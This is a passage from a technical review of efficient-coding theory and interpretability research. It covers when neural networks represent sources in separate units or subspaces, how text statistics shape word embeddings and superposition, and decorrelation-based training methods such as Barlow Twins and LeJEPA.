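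Whether the best code has separate units depends only on the covariances and the most extreme samples. Dorrell and colleagues also give a geometric version, in which the samples are points and a boundary fits tightly around them like a rubber band. The best code has separate units if that boundary encloses a particular ellipse. For two uncorrelated sources that run from −1 to 1, the ellipse is a circle with a radius of 1. In the example, the boundary passes within 0.85 of the centre on the lower left, so it does not enclose the whole circle.

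The condition always holds if the data include every combination of the sources' extreme values, a property that Dorrell and colleagues call range independence. The condition can also hold without range independence. With 100 uncorrelated sources that run from −1 to 1, a unit that adds them all together saves energy only if their sum never falls below −10, whereas the sum would be −100 if all the sources were at their minimum.

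Sources can be range independent and still strongly dependent. Suppose two sources each take the values −1 and 1 equally often and agree in 98% of samples. Their total correlation is 0.86 bits, higher than the 0.75 bits in the 24 samples. All four combinations still occur, so the best code keeps the sources separate. Separating them saves only a little energy, because a unit that computes s₁ − s₂ has an energy of 4.08, compared with 4 for two separate units.

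A code that followed Barlow's principle could keep one unit for the first source and replace the other with a unit for "the two sources agree". The total correlation would then be zero, but the new unit would be less readable. A linear network cannot compute that unit, so the theorem does not compare the two codes directly. Still, the example shows that a code with one unit per source can have much more redundancy between its units than another code that preserves the same information.

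Dorrell and colleagues tested the theorem by generating many data sets and finding the best code for each. The inequality correctly predicted which codes had separate units, but the total correlation between the sources did not.

The theorem has two important limitations. First, it requires perfect reconstruction, so a rare combination counts as much as a common one. When Dorrell and colleagues used the four corners of a square and gave one a probability of 1%, the network kept the sources separate if reconstruction errors were penalized heavily enough. With a lighter penalty, it reconstructed the rare corner inaccurately and mixed the sources.

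Second, the result depends on penalising squared activity. If the penalty is on the sum of the activities, as in a basic sparse autoencoder, mixed and separate codes can incur the same penalty even for range-independent sources. In the worked example, the bias of a mixed unit would add 2 to the penalty, and the biases of two separate units would add 1 each.

### Tests on nonlinear networks

The theorem covers only linear codes, so Dorrell and colleagues tested whether extreme combinations also matter in nonlinear networks. In one task, each input was a 9-by-9 image with one pixel switched on. The network had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in ("where") and its position within that region ("what"). It had 25 hidden ReLU units, and training penalised activity and weights.

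When all 81 combinations were equally common, separate hidden units represented "what" and "where". The researchers then made the two sources dependent in three ways:

- They removed combinations from one corner of the 9 by 9 grid of "what" and "where" values. Removing a single combination had little effect, but removing more produced mixed units.
- They removed combinations along the diagonals, starting from the middle. This caused much less mixing.
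- They repeated combinations along a diagonal, so that the sources became correlated but every combination still occurred. This also caused less mixing than cutting a corner, for the same mutual information between the sources.

Without the biological constraints, the hidden units mixed "what" and "where" even when the two were independent, so independent sources alone do not lead a network to develop separate units.

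Two further experiments gave similar results. One used a nonlinear autoencoder with three sources and six latent units. The other used 12,288 realistic computer-generated images with six sources, and a network designed to separate the sources by restricting each latent unit to ten values. In both, cutting a corner from the sources' joint range caused more mixing than removing central data or adding correlations that left the corners in place. But the match with the theory was only qualitative, since the theorem does not predict how much mixing a nonlinear network should show.

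Experiments with periodic signals show that zero covariance is not enough to make a network represent two signals in separate units. Dorrell and colleagues trained a linear recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself at each time step, to produce two cosine waves. If one wave has twice the frequency of the other, their covariance is zero, but the slower wave determines the faster one because cos 2t = 2cos²t − 1. When the slower wave is at either extreme, the faster one is at its maximum, so two corners of the joint range are missing. The network's units mixed these waves. When the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, the waves came arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and the units separated them. The units also separated waves with ratios such as 3 to 2, which are dependent but come close enough to the corners.

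Range independence may also explain why two 2019 experiments on rodents disagreed about grid cells, which are neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves around. In the study by Boccara and colleagues, the firing positions shifted towards rewards, so the cells responded to both place and reward. In the study by Butler and colleagues, the cells continued to represent only place. Boccara's team kept the possible reward locations fixed for a day, which made many combinations of place and reward impossible. Butler's team included periods with randomly placed rewards, so every combination could occur, although some were much more common than others.

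Dorrell and colleagues reproduced this difference in a linear recurrent network that tracked its position and its distance from a reward. Its units remained separate as the proportion of rooms with fixed rewards increased, and became mixed only when every room had them. This supports the explanation, but the theory was fitted to a known discrepancy and has not yet predicted a new one in animals.

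### Sources that overlap in the input

In the 2024 theorem, the network has direct access to the sources. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington extended the theorem in *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) to sources that reach the network in any linear mixture that can be undone. They again found a necessary and sufficient condition, but it now depends on how the sources are mixed.

If two sources have overlapping directions in the input, the weight penalty favours units that respond to both, so even sources with a rectangular range can end up in mixed units. Overlap can also lead to separation, because the effects of the weights and the range may oppose each other. In one example, the network mixed two sources with orthogonal directions but separated them when the directions overlapped by a particular amount. When directions overlap, the result also depends on the strength of the weight penalty. Range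 alone therefore reliably predicts whether sources get separate units only when their directions are orthogonal.

Dorrell and colleagues also asked when it makes sense to interpret single units. Rotating a code preserves its information and the similarity between its responses to different inputs, but changes what every unit responds to. If activity cannot be negative, many rotations are impossible because they would push some unit below zero. When the units' responses differ enough from one another, the units can only be reordered, so every optimal network has the same set of units. Units that respond to heavily overlapping ranges of inputs may not meet this condition. The general method also assumes more units than data points, which is far from true of a language model.

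Even a single source may not get a single kind of unit. Neurons in the retina often split one variable between an "on" cell for high values and an "off" cell for low ones. Dorrell and colleagues showed that for a non-negative source I, one kind of unit is more efficient than two if

P(I = 0) > (E[I])² / E[I²]

For example, if a source is sometimes zero and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold is 3/7, so the source needs only "on" units if it is zero more than about 43% of the time. Sparsity does affect how readable the units are here, because a less sparse source would be split between two kinds of unit.

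### Five hidden processes and two possible codes

The experiments described so far concern single units. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network represents each source in its own subspace, meaning a group of directions rather than a single one. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next token in artificial sequences.

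Suppose a reader is unsure whether it is raining and whether a shop is open. A joint representation assigns a probability to each of the four combinations, which takes three numbers because the probabilities add up to one. A factored representation needs only two, the probability of rain and the probability that the shop is open. It loses no information if the weather and the shop's being open are independent given what the reader has read. But if the text implies that the shop is open exactly when it is dry, the two probabilities do not include that connection.

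The savings grow quickly with the number of sources. Shai and colleagues generated sequences from five hidden processes. Three switched at random between three hidden states and emitted one of three symbols at each step. The other two emitted one of four symbols and had a more abstract state, which also takes two numbers to describe. Each combination of five symbols became a single token, which gave 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus one marking the start of a sequence. The network received only the tokens' identities, with no indication that each had five parts.

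To predict the next token, the network has to estimate the state of every process from the tokens so far. A joint representation would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored one would need only 5 × 2 = 10. The main network had four layers and 120 dimensions. The researchers also trained networks with up to 480 dimensions, enough for either representation.

When the five processes were independent, the network learned a factored representation. The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations fell from about 100 at the start of training to 11 at the end. A factored code was predicted to need 10, and a joint code 135. Even networks with room for the full joint representation learned the factored one.

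To find each process's subspace, the researchers varied the symbols from that process, held the other four fixed and applied PCA to the activations. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, but together the subspaces spanned only 12, so they were close to orthogonal but shared some directions. The separation began in the network's first step, which converts each token into a vector. These vectors varied along only about 12 directions, which grouped the tokens by the hidden symbols they contained.

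Shai and colleagues then linked the processes in a chain, so that the symbols from earlier processes affected how later ones behaved. The processes were no longer independent, but they were conditionally independent given the tokens, so the network could update its estimate for each process separately without losing information. The network again learned a factored representation, with about 10 dimensions, so covariance between the sources' states did not prevent it from giving them separate subspaces.

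### Factoring when it costs accuracy

In the third experiment, the researchers replaced a proportion ε of the tokens with random ones. This links the five processes, because noise replaces all five hidden symbols at once. If a token is very unlikely given the first process's probable state, it may be noise, so the network should also give less weight to what the token implies about the second process. A factored representation keeps a separate estimate for each process, so it cannot represent all of these links and cannot be perfectly accurate.

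At every noise level, up to an ε of 0.5, the activations shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They later spread into more dimensions, especially with more noise, and predictions improved. When ε was 0.05 or less, the final representation remained close to the factored one. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards factored representations, and that training overcomes this bias only when the loss keeps favouring a different one.

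The early stage of training fits that conclusion, but gradient descent might learn the state of each process first even without a bias towards factoring, because knowing the states probably improves predictions more than knowing the connections between processes. The measure of dimension also leaves out the last 5% of the variance, which could include information about those connections.

The result is only partly specific to transformers. A simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions needed about 10 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance, but one with 64 needed about 16. LSTMs, another type of recurrent network, also spread their activity more widely. All of these networks were still much closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

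### Separate units and separate subspaces

Networks in both lines of work separated statistically dependent sources, but for different reasons. In Dorrell and colleagues' theory, separation depends on non-negative units and an energy cost. Shai and colleagues used no weight decay, the standard penalty on squared weights, and measured activations that can be negative. Their networks separated the sources because estimating each source separately was enough, or nearly enough, to predict accurately.

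A person can interpret the units one by one if each represents one source, but if each source has its own subspace, they must first find the subspace and then work out what its directions mean. Rotating all the activations would keep the subspaces orthogonal but make every unit respond to all five processes.

Directions inside a subspace need not be interpretable either. A belief about three hidden states is a point in a triangle, with one corner for certainty about each state. If the triangle is equilateral, the directions from its centre to its corners are 120 degrees apart. Two axes at right angles can line up with at most one of these directions, so at least one axis will mix the probabilities of different states. Shai and colleagues point out that these overlapping directions are useful because they place beliefs that lead to similar predictions close together. A method seeking orthogonal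 or independent axes within the subspace could miss this structure.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, compared units and subspaces directly, including in networks trained on real text. They looked for two parts of a network's activity, each supporting one function. The strictest version of the test required each part to be a set of existing units. The next allowed them to rotate the activations first, and the loosest allowed any invertible linear map that kept distortion of the activations within a limit.

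Recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks were tested by setting one part to zero at a time and measuring performance. A high score means removing the first part harmed only the first task and removing the second harmed only the second. In the language model Pythia 410M, the test was how well one part found sentences with the same grammar and the other found sentences with the same meaning. A score of 1 means only the intended part could find the matching sentences, and 0 means both parts did equally well.

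| Network and property | Existing units | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with softplus units, two tasks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Recurrent network with tanh units, two tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Pythia 410M, grammar | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 410M, meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The two recurrent networks differ in a way that fits the theory of Whittington and colleagues. Single units specialised in one task in the softplus network, where activations are always positive. In the tanh network, where activations can be negative, the tasks separated only after a rotation or a linear map. Saha and colleagues did not test whether non-negativity caused the difference.

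The results for Pythia show that a model can have separate subspaces without having specialised units. They do not show that these subspaces would be found without supervision, because Saha and colleagues chose grammar and meaning in advance and trained the transformation on pairs of sentences that shared one but not the other. They also did not remove either subspace from the language model to see whether the model lost the corresponding ability.

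### From small tasks to large models

The controlled experiments leave out superposition, which may be a main difficulty in interpreting language models. The autoencoder of Dorrell and colleagues had more units than sources, and the main transformer of Shai and colleagues had 120 dimensions for a representation that needed 10. These experiments do not show which sources would share directions in a network with too few dimensions to give each source its own.

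The sequences were also much simpler than text. They used a vocabulary of 433 tokens, were between 8 and 101 tokens long, and came from five processes that were all active at every step, whereas most topics are absent from most passages of text. Shai and colleagues consider it plausible that factoring extends to larger models, because it would save even more dimensions there, but they did not test this.

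Researchers who study a language model do not have a list of its sources, and an incomplete list can make a readable unit look mixed. Dorrell and colleagues showed this with a recurrent network that tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but range independent. Each unit represented only one object. When the researchers analysed the units as if they knew of only two objects, the units for the third appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two.

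## How text differs from natural images, and what its correlations make networks learn

Much of the evidence on Barlow's principle comes from photographs, while the networks people most want to interpret learn from text. Text is also highly redundant, but in a different way, so results about pixels may not apply to words.

### Pixels and words

Pixel brightness varies continuously, whereas a token is one item from a list, with no values between items. Programs usually represent a word as a one-hot vector, which has a coordinate for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word that is present and 0 everywhere else. ICA and sparse coding both assume that the data are weighted sums of sources, which does not suit a single one-hot vector because it records only one word. The assumption is more plausible for a record of all the words in a passage, since a passage about cooking in France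 will contain words related to both cooking and France. Researchers can also apply both methods to a network's activations, which are continuous.

A single pixel means almost nothing, so the puzzle in work on images is how readable units arise from unreadable ones. A language model instead starts with readable one-hot units, each standing for one token, and packs them into far fewer dimensions.

Photographs are roughly stationary (their statistics are nearly the same everywhere in the frame), which is why PCA finds gratings in image patches. Text is also roughly stationary along its length, so "salt" and "pepper" are about as likely to appear together on page 10 as on page 200. But the vocabulary has no such symmetry, because shifting every word one place in the dictionary would replace "salt" and "pepper" with two unrelated words. PCA on word statistics can therefore find directions that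 depend on content, which weakens one of the main reasons for preferring ICA or sparse coding over PCA.

Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common word is about 1/n times as common as the first. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words that obeyed the law exactly, the most common word would make up 10% of the text, the top hundred 53%, and the rarer half of the vocabulary only 7%. The heavy tails in images are in the distribution of one filter's responses across patches, rather than in how often different units are active.

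Zipf's law supports sparse coding's assumption that most units are off most of the time. It also makes nearly every word strongly non-Gaussian, as ICA requires, but this reflects how rare the word is, whatever it means. The excess kurtosis of an on-off unit that is on with probability p is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, which is 5.1 for a word in a tenth of passages and 995 for a word in a thousandth. A search for high kurtosis could therefore find rare words instead of the sources behind them. PCA has the opposite problem of favoring common words, because they have the most variance. According to *Deconstructing and reconstructing word embedding algorithms* (2019), the leading methods for representing words as vectors all balance the strong signals in this uneven distribution against the weak ones.

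In both text and images, dependence extends over many distances. Neighbouring words, unlike neighbouring pixels, seldom resemble each other, but grammar restricts which words can follow which, and a shared topic links words that are pages apart. In their standard forms, ICA and sparse coding ignore the order of their samples, so they can find dependence only within whatever researchers choose as a sample. For example, a sample that lists a passage's words without their order retains the topic but loses the difference between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

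ICA assumes that sources are independent, but topics and hierarchies make the concepts in text depend on each other. A passage that mentions a violin is more likely to mention an orchestra, and a passage about beagles is always about dogs. Sparse coding can handle the first case, because violins and orchestras also appear separately. In the second case, the direction for "dog" appears either alone or added to the direction for "beagle", but the "beagle" direction never appears alone. The sparsest code uses a single unit for the sum, which is one way that feature absorption can arise. Photographs also contain hierarchies, such as wheels on cars, but small patches rarely show them.

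### Prediction instead of encoding

The training objective also differs. A sparse coding model has to reconstruct its input, and Barlow's relays had to preserve most of the information in theirs. A language model is trained to minimise −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the next token. This loss has no term for the number of active units, their covariance or the information they retain about earlier tokens. The model can therefore discard any detail that does not help it predict and keep several copies of one that does.

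Prediction depends on redundancy. If each token were independent of the ones before it, no model could do better than guessing from overall token frequencies. A good predictor can also compress text by giving short codes to the tokens it predicts are likely. This makes the file smaller, but it does not require the network's own units to be few, sparse or independent. Barlow's 1989 description of redundancy as knowledge of "what usually happens" fits a language model better than his picture of a relay that removes redundancy.

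### Directions from word co-occurrence

Word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words, are a simpler case in which researchers can derive the learned features mathematically. The program word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, learns embeddings by training a two-layer linear network to distinguish pairs of words that occur near each other from random pairs.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced word2vec's loss with an approximation that they could solve. They proved that, with a suitable weighting of word pairs, embeddings of d dimensions encode the top d eigenvectors of the matrix

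M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

where P_i is the frequency of word i, and P_ij is the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other. Every entry would be zero if text consisted of independently drawn words. An entry is 0.67 if two words co-occur twice as often as independence implies, and −2 if they never co-occur.

M approximates log(P_ij / P_i P_j), the pointwise mutual information (PMI). The average PMI over co-occurring pairs is the mutual information between nearby words, which for two variables equals their total correlation. A word embedding therefore stores, in compressed form, the redundancy that Barlow's code would have removed.

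A model whose weights start at very small random values learns the eigenvectors one at a time, in order of their eigenvalues. In a model trained on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a 10,000-word vocabulary and 200 dimensions, the words closest to the first principal component were people's names. The second component was about government, the third was about geography, and the 11th was still recognisably about warfare. By the 100th, the closest words were a jumble that included "il", "northern", "worker" and "ireland".

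Besides the topics, the theory predicts roughly how well word2vec solves analogies, such as finding the word that is to "king" as "woman" is to "man" by adding and subtracting vectors. Karkada and colleagues found that embeddings computed directly from M, with no training, solved 66.3% of a standard set, compared with 68.0% for word2vec. Embeddings computed from PMI solved only 8.4%, because PMI falls towards minus infinity for pairs of words that rarely co-occur, and those pairs dominate the fit.

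Pairwise statistics therefore yield meaningful directions in text, though not in image patches. These directions do not correspond to individual units, because the loss depends only on the inner products between embeddings, and so every rotation of the embedding space gives the same loss. A researcher has to apply PCA to find the topics. Even then, some meaningful directions, such as the difference between "went" and "going", are spread over several components.

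### Why attributes come before their combinations

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains these results with a model in which each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female. In the simplest version, both values of an attribute are equally common. Each attribute has a strength s between 0 and 1, and it multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by 1 + s if they share its value and by 1 − s if they do not.

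Suppose the attribute "royal" has a strength of 0.5 and "female" has a strength of 0.4. King and queen match on "royal" but differ on "female", so they co-occur 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times as often as chance. King and woman differ on both, so they co-occur 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 times as often as chance. The table gives the non-constant eigenvectors of the resulting four-word matrix, with their eigenvalues before and after taking logarithms of the matrix entries.

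| Direction | King | Queen | Man | Woman | Eigenvalue of ratios | Eigenvalue of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal | + | + | − | − | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Female | − | + | − | + | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Exactly one of the two | + | − | − | + | 0.8 | 0 |

The third direction, which combines the other two, is the kind of unit that made one of the codes for French texts and numbers hard to read. When the words are equally common, independence cannot distinguish this combination from the other two directions, but pairwise statistics can, because its effect is the product of their two strengths and is weaker than either. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and removes the combination, so king − man + woman equals queen exactly. Without logarithms, a combination of two strong attributes can outrank a weak attribute, and analogies then fail as the number of dimensions grows.

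The argument requires the attributes to differ in strength. If "royal" and "female" were equally strong, their eigenvalues would be equal, and PCA could return any rotation of the two. The analogy would still hold, but the individual components would be as arbitrary as whitened coordinates. This could be one reason abstract relations spread over several components in real embeddings.

Korchinski and colleagues also explain why analogies still work after researchers delete every co-occurrence of the pairs that illustrate them, such as king with queen and man with woman. Gender affects how a word co-occurs with the whole vocabulary, so the deleted pairs are a tiny part of the evidence. In a simulation with 12 attributes, analogies worked well even with added noise and only 15% of the words, which leaves less than 3% of the co-occurrence matrix. The model leaves out words with several meanings,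 such as "bank", and attributes that form a hierarchy.

### Months, years and places

Some groups of words have positions on a grid. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found that how often two months co-occur in text depends mainly on the time between them (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026). A ring of months therefore has the same symmetry as a ring of pixels, and PCA returns waves for the same reason. The first two components are a cosine and a sine of the time of year, which place the months in order on a circle.

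Co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the time between two months. If the year has length 2 and co-occurrence falls by a factor of e over a time σ, the variance along the nth pair of components is approximately proportional to

1 / (1 + σ²π²n²)

For a σ of three months, or 0.5 on this scale, the first pair of components has about three times the variance of the second pair and nearly seven times that of the third. A plot of the first two components therefore shows a circle, and later components add ripples. The same theory predicts an open, rippled curve for historical years and slow changes across the map for American states. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of large language models.

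The wave components that PCA finds are more informative for months than for photographs. A grating describes positions within an image patch, which are of little interest, but a month's position in the year is most of what the word means. PCA still finds a meaningful plane and not meaningful units, because the cosine and sine components have equal variance. Any rotation of the axes within the plane is equally good, and no axis represents April alone.

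The circle also remains when the direct evidence for it is removed. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences between months from statistics for 25,000 words, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in the right order. They left out May because it is also a verb. The order remained because the time of year is a hidden source that affects many other words, such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but number words were not.

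These proofs concern embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, whereas language models adjust their representations to the context. When a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the circle became more regular from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues nonetheless expect pairwise statistics to matter in larger models, citing evidence that language models learn simple correlations before complex ones. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) similarly treats concepts as principal components of the training data's statistics, in a simplified model of next-token prediction.

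However, a language model does not always learn the leading components of word embeddings first. Those components are topics, but *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) reported that a language model learned parts of speech before topics.

### When interference helps

Correlations also affect how features share dimensions in superposition. The usual account treats interference between features as noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this account with two independent on-off features represented in opposite directions along one dimension. If each is on with probability p, a decoder with a ReLU makes mistakes only when both are on. It explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99% for features that are on 1% of the time. A linear decoder explains at most half,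 however rare the features are.

Two features that always occur together are better represented by identical vectors of length 1/√2. When both features are on, each contributes 0.5 to its own reading and 0.5 to the other's, so both readings are exactly 1. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) calls this constructive interference. It needs no ReLU to filter anything out, and the squared lengths of the two vectors add up to 1 instead of 2.

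To find out whether networks exploit this, Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on text. They divided the Wikipedia articles of the WikiText-103 collection into lines and paragraphs and took every block of 20 consecutive ones as a sample. Each sample became a vector of 10,000 ones and zeros that recorded which of the 10,000 most common words it contained, after they had excluded prepositions and similar function words. There were about 1.6 million training samples. The autoencoder compressed each vector f to m numbers and rebuilt it as

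f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Each column wᵢ of W is the direction for one word. Before the ReLU, the reading for word i is

‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

where the sum covers all the other words. The first term is the word's own signal and the second is interference. Because the inputs are known words, the researchers could measure both directly, which they could not have done with the unknown features of a language model.

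Weight decay gives a reason to expect constructive interference, because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. If a network filters out interference with ReLUs, each of d features needs a direction of length about one, so this sum is about d. The best linear autoencoder instead projects the data onto the top m principal components, and its squared weights add up to m. With 10,000 words and 200 latent dimensions, the sum is about 10,000 with ReLU filtering and 200 with the projection. Weight decay therefore favours the projection, provided that a few components account for most of the covariance.

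The two solutions can coexist. Real text varies in more than m directions, so projecting it onto m directions leaves errors, including some that make absent words appear present. A ReLU with a negative bias can suppress these errors even when the directions exploit the correlations.

A small test with 12 artificial features, correlated as if arranged around a ring, showed both. With fewer than six latent dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle, as PCA would. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs and filtered out the interference. With 12, it gave each feature its own orthogonal direction, so the circle disappeared.

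### Christmas and the Beatles

The autoencoders trained on text also grouped related words when they had few latent dimensions. With 200 dimensions, a two-dimensional map of the word directions showed clusters of verbs, names and sporting terms, among others. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. Clusters on such a map have to be judged by eye, but the pattern is consistent with the argument about weights.

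The months formed a circle in PCA of both the data and the directions that an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions had learned. No two months had orthogonal directions, but a linear decoder could still recover the months with an R² of 0.98. The interference between the months was therefore not noise that a ReLU had to remove.

The autoencoder represented "Christmas" in the direction of the months it tends to appear with. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the autoencoder's output for it was 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas", other words such as "December" brought this output closer to 1. When a passage mentioned all 12 months, their contributions nearly cancelled out, so the autoencoder did not wrongly output "Christmas".

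Words related to the Beatles are a more extreme case. The band's name and its members' surnames were too rare to have nearly independent directions, and the autoencoder barely responded to any of them alone. In real passages, its R² for these words exceeded 0.5 because it inferred much of each word's presence from the rest of the passage. Its negative bias prevented false positives when a similar passage did not contain the word.

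A linear decoder recovered only common words. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words met a threshold of 0.5 with a linear decoder, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder to meet it. More than half of the vocabulary was in neither group. Words that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, still formed sensible clusters. The neighbours of a word's direction can therefore suggest a clear meaning even when the network has little information about whether that word is present.

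Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters, and a circle for the days of the week, in a second collection of web text. They also trained a two-layer transformer to report which words had appeared so far, and it too produced clusters and a circle of months. They did not test a model trained to predict the next token, and most of their results concern autoencoders that use the same weights for encoding and decoding.

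### Redundancy put to use

A code of the kind Barlow proposed in 1961 would represent the season once and give "Christmas" extra activity only when the season did not already imply it. The autoencoder instead keeps the dependence between "December" and "Christmas", records it in the angle between their directions, and uses each word as evidence for the other, which it could not do if the dependence were removed. Atick made a related point about the retina, where redundancy helps to separate a signal from noise. In the autoencoder, redundancy helps to recover a signal damaged by compression.

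Passing 10,000 inputs through a few hundred units is a form of economy, but the experimenters chose the number of units, and the loss does not favour decorrelated ones. Rotating the latent space changes the covariance of the units but not WᵀW, so the loss stays the same. The correlations in the text determine the angles between the words' directions, not what any single unit responds to. When related words have overlapping directions, it is a sign that the network has learned the statistics of text, not that it has failed to separate its features.

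### Correlations and repeatable arrangements

Correlations can also make the result of training more predictable. Suppose a linear autoencoder has to compress two features, each with unit variance and a correlation of ρ, into one dimension. The smallest possible error is 1 − |ρ|, out of a total variance of 2. If ρ is 0.9, the best code gives both features the same direction and loses 5% of the variance. If ρ is zero, every direction loses half, so none is better than another.

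Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this effect with small networks that had to identify which of six classes had the most evidence in the input. The networks had only two dimensions to represent all six classes. Under each of three conditions, they trained ten networks with different random starting values. They calculated the cosines between the 15 pairs of class directions in each network, then correlated these cosines between every pair of networks.

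| Inputs for different classes | Average similarity of arrangements |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 |
| Correlated in pairs | 0.47 |
| Correlated around a ring of all six classes | 0.92 |

The networks differed most in how they arranged the classes when the inputs were independent, as the sources are in ICA. They may still have represented the classes, since the measure compares only the angles. In this task, correlations between the inputs made the geometry predictable.

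### Circles without correlations

Networks can learn orderly shapes that don't come from the statistics of the input. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using 1,000 cities. Each pair appeared only once, so the inputs had no correlations that could reveal which cities were close together. The network still learned a map, and a linear decoder fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98.

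The network also relied on these coordinates. Removing everything from the embedding space except the coordinates' directions lowered its accuracy only from 98% to 93%, while removing those directions lowered it to 22%. Another network formed circles while learning to add numbers modulo 113, again without correlated inputs. In both cases the shape arose because it was useful for the task, so no one could have predicted it from the redundancy of the input.

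Representing the months as a circle is useful to a language model that has to work out which month comes five months after November, but correlations in its training text also produce a circle. The shape alone is therefore not enough to tell which was the cause.

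## Networks trained to have decorrelated or independent units

Adding a penalty on correlated or dependent units to the training loss is the most direct way to test whether low redundancy makes units easier to interpret. Many researchers have trained networks with such penalties, but usually to improve accuracy, and few have asked people to judge how interpretable the units are.

### Decorrelated embeddings

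One such method takes its name from Barlow. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, in *Barlow Twins* (2021), trained a network on photographs without labels. They made two distorted copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and passed both through the same network. The network's output is an embedding of the image. For output units i and j, let Cᵢⱼ be the correlation, across a batch of photographs, between unit i's response to one copy and unit j's response to the other. The loss is

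L = Σ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ Cᵢⱼ²

where the second sum covers all pairs of different units and λ is 0.005. The first term pushes the diagonal of the matrix C towards one, which makes each unit respond in the same way to both copies. The second pushes all the other entries towards zero, which decorrelates the units.

Zbontar and colleagues cite Barlow's goal of a factorial code, but their loss penalizes only linear dependence between units. Like whitening, it also doesn't determine a unique set of units. The loss is zero when the units are decorrelated and respond identically to both copies of an input, and it stays at zero however the embeddings are rotated.

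The encoder has 2,048 output units and feeds a second network, the projector, which has three layers of 8,192 units. The loss applies to the projector's output, but later tasks use the encoder's output, so the units they use may remain correlated. Because the projector's last layer is linear, it could rotate the embeddings by any angle without changing the encoder.

Decorrelation improves accuracy. A linear classifier trained on the encoder's output identified 73.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.5% for a network of the same design trained with labels. In shorter training runs, accuracy was 71.4% with both terms of the loss, 57.3% without the decorrelation term and 0.1% without the other term. These figures don't show whether the units are readable, because a linear classifier can compensate for any rotation of its input. The tests did not assess individual units, either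 with human judges or with a metric.

VICReg, a related method from 2022, penalises covariance instead of correlation. A separate term keeps each unit's standard deviation above a threshold, so the network cannot lower the covariances by making its units constant (Oursland, 2026, *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*).

### Independence in every direction

The more recent *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) goes beyond decorrelation by training units to be independent. It uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which learns to predict the embedding of one view of an image from the embedding of another. Such a network could predict perfectly by giving every image the same embedding. To prevent this, LeJEPA trains the embeddings to follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, in which the units are independent Gaussians with equal variance. Its penalty,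 SIGReg, projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and measures how far the projections along each direction are from a standard Gaussian distribution.

Balestriero and LeCun chose the isotropic Gaussian as their target because no one knows in advance what tasks the embeddings will serve. Suppose two directions have variances of 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 1. When someone fits a linear model to noisy labels, the variance of each fitted weight is inversely proportional to the variance along its direction. The total variance of the weights is then a third higher, since it is proportional to 2.67 instead of 2. For some nonlinear methods, such as averaging the labels of nearby examples, Balestriero and LeCun prove that the isotropic Gaussian is the best distribution overall.

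The isotropic Gaussian target has zero total correlation, which is more than Barlow Twins requires. But it does not favor any particular set of axes, because the units of an isotropic Gaussian are independent under every rotation. Comon's theorem excludes this case. A network could therefore meet the target perfectly with units that no one could describe, even if a suitable rotation might make the same information easy to read.

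In practice, the networks do not reach the target. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) tested SIGReg on batches of 256 artificial 64-dimensional embeddings. They confined the embeddings to fewer dimensions and adjusted them to minimize the penalty. A statistical test based on SIGReg accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions as Gaussian, and 90% of those confined to 32.

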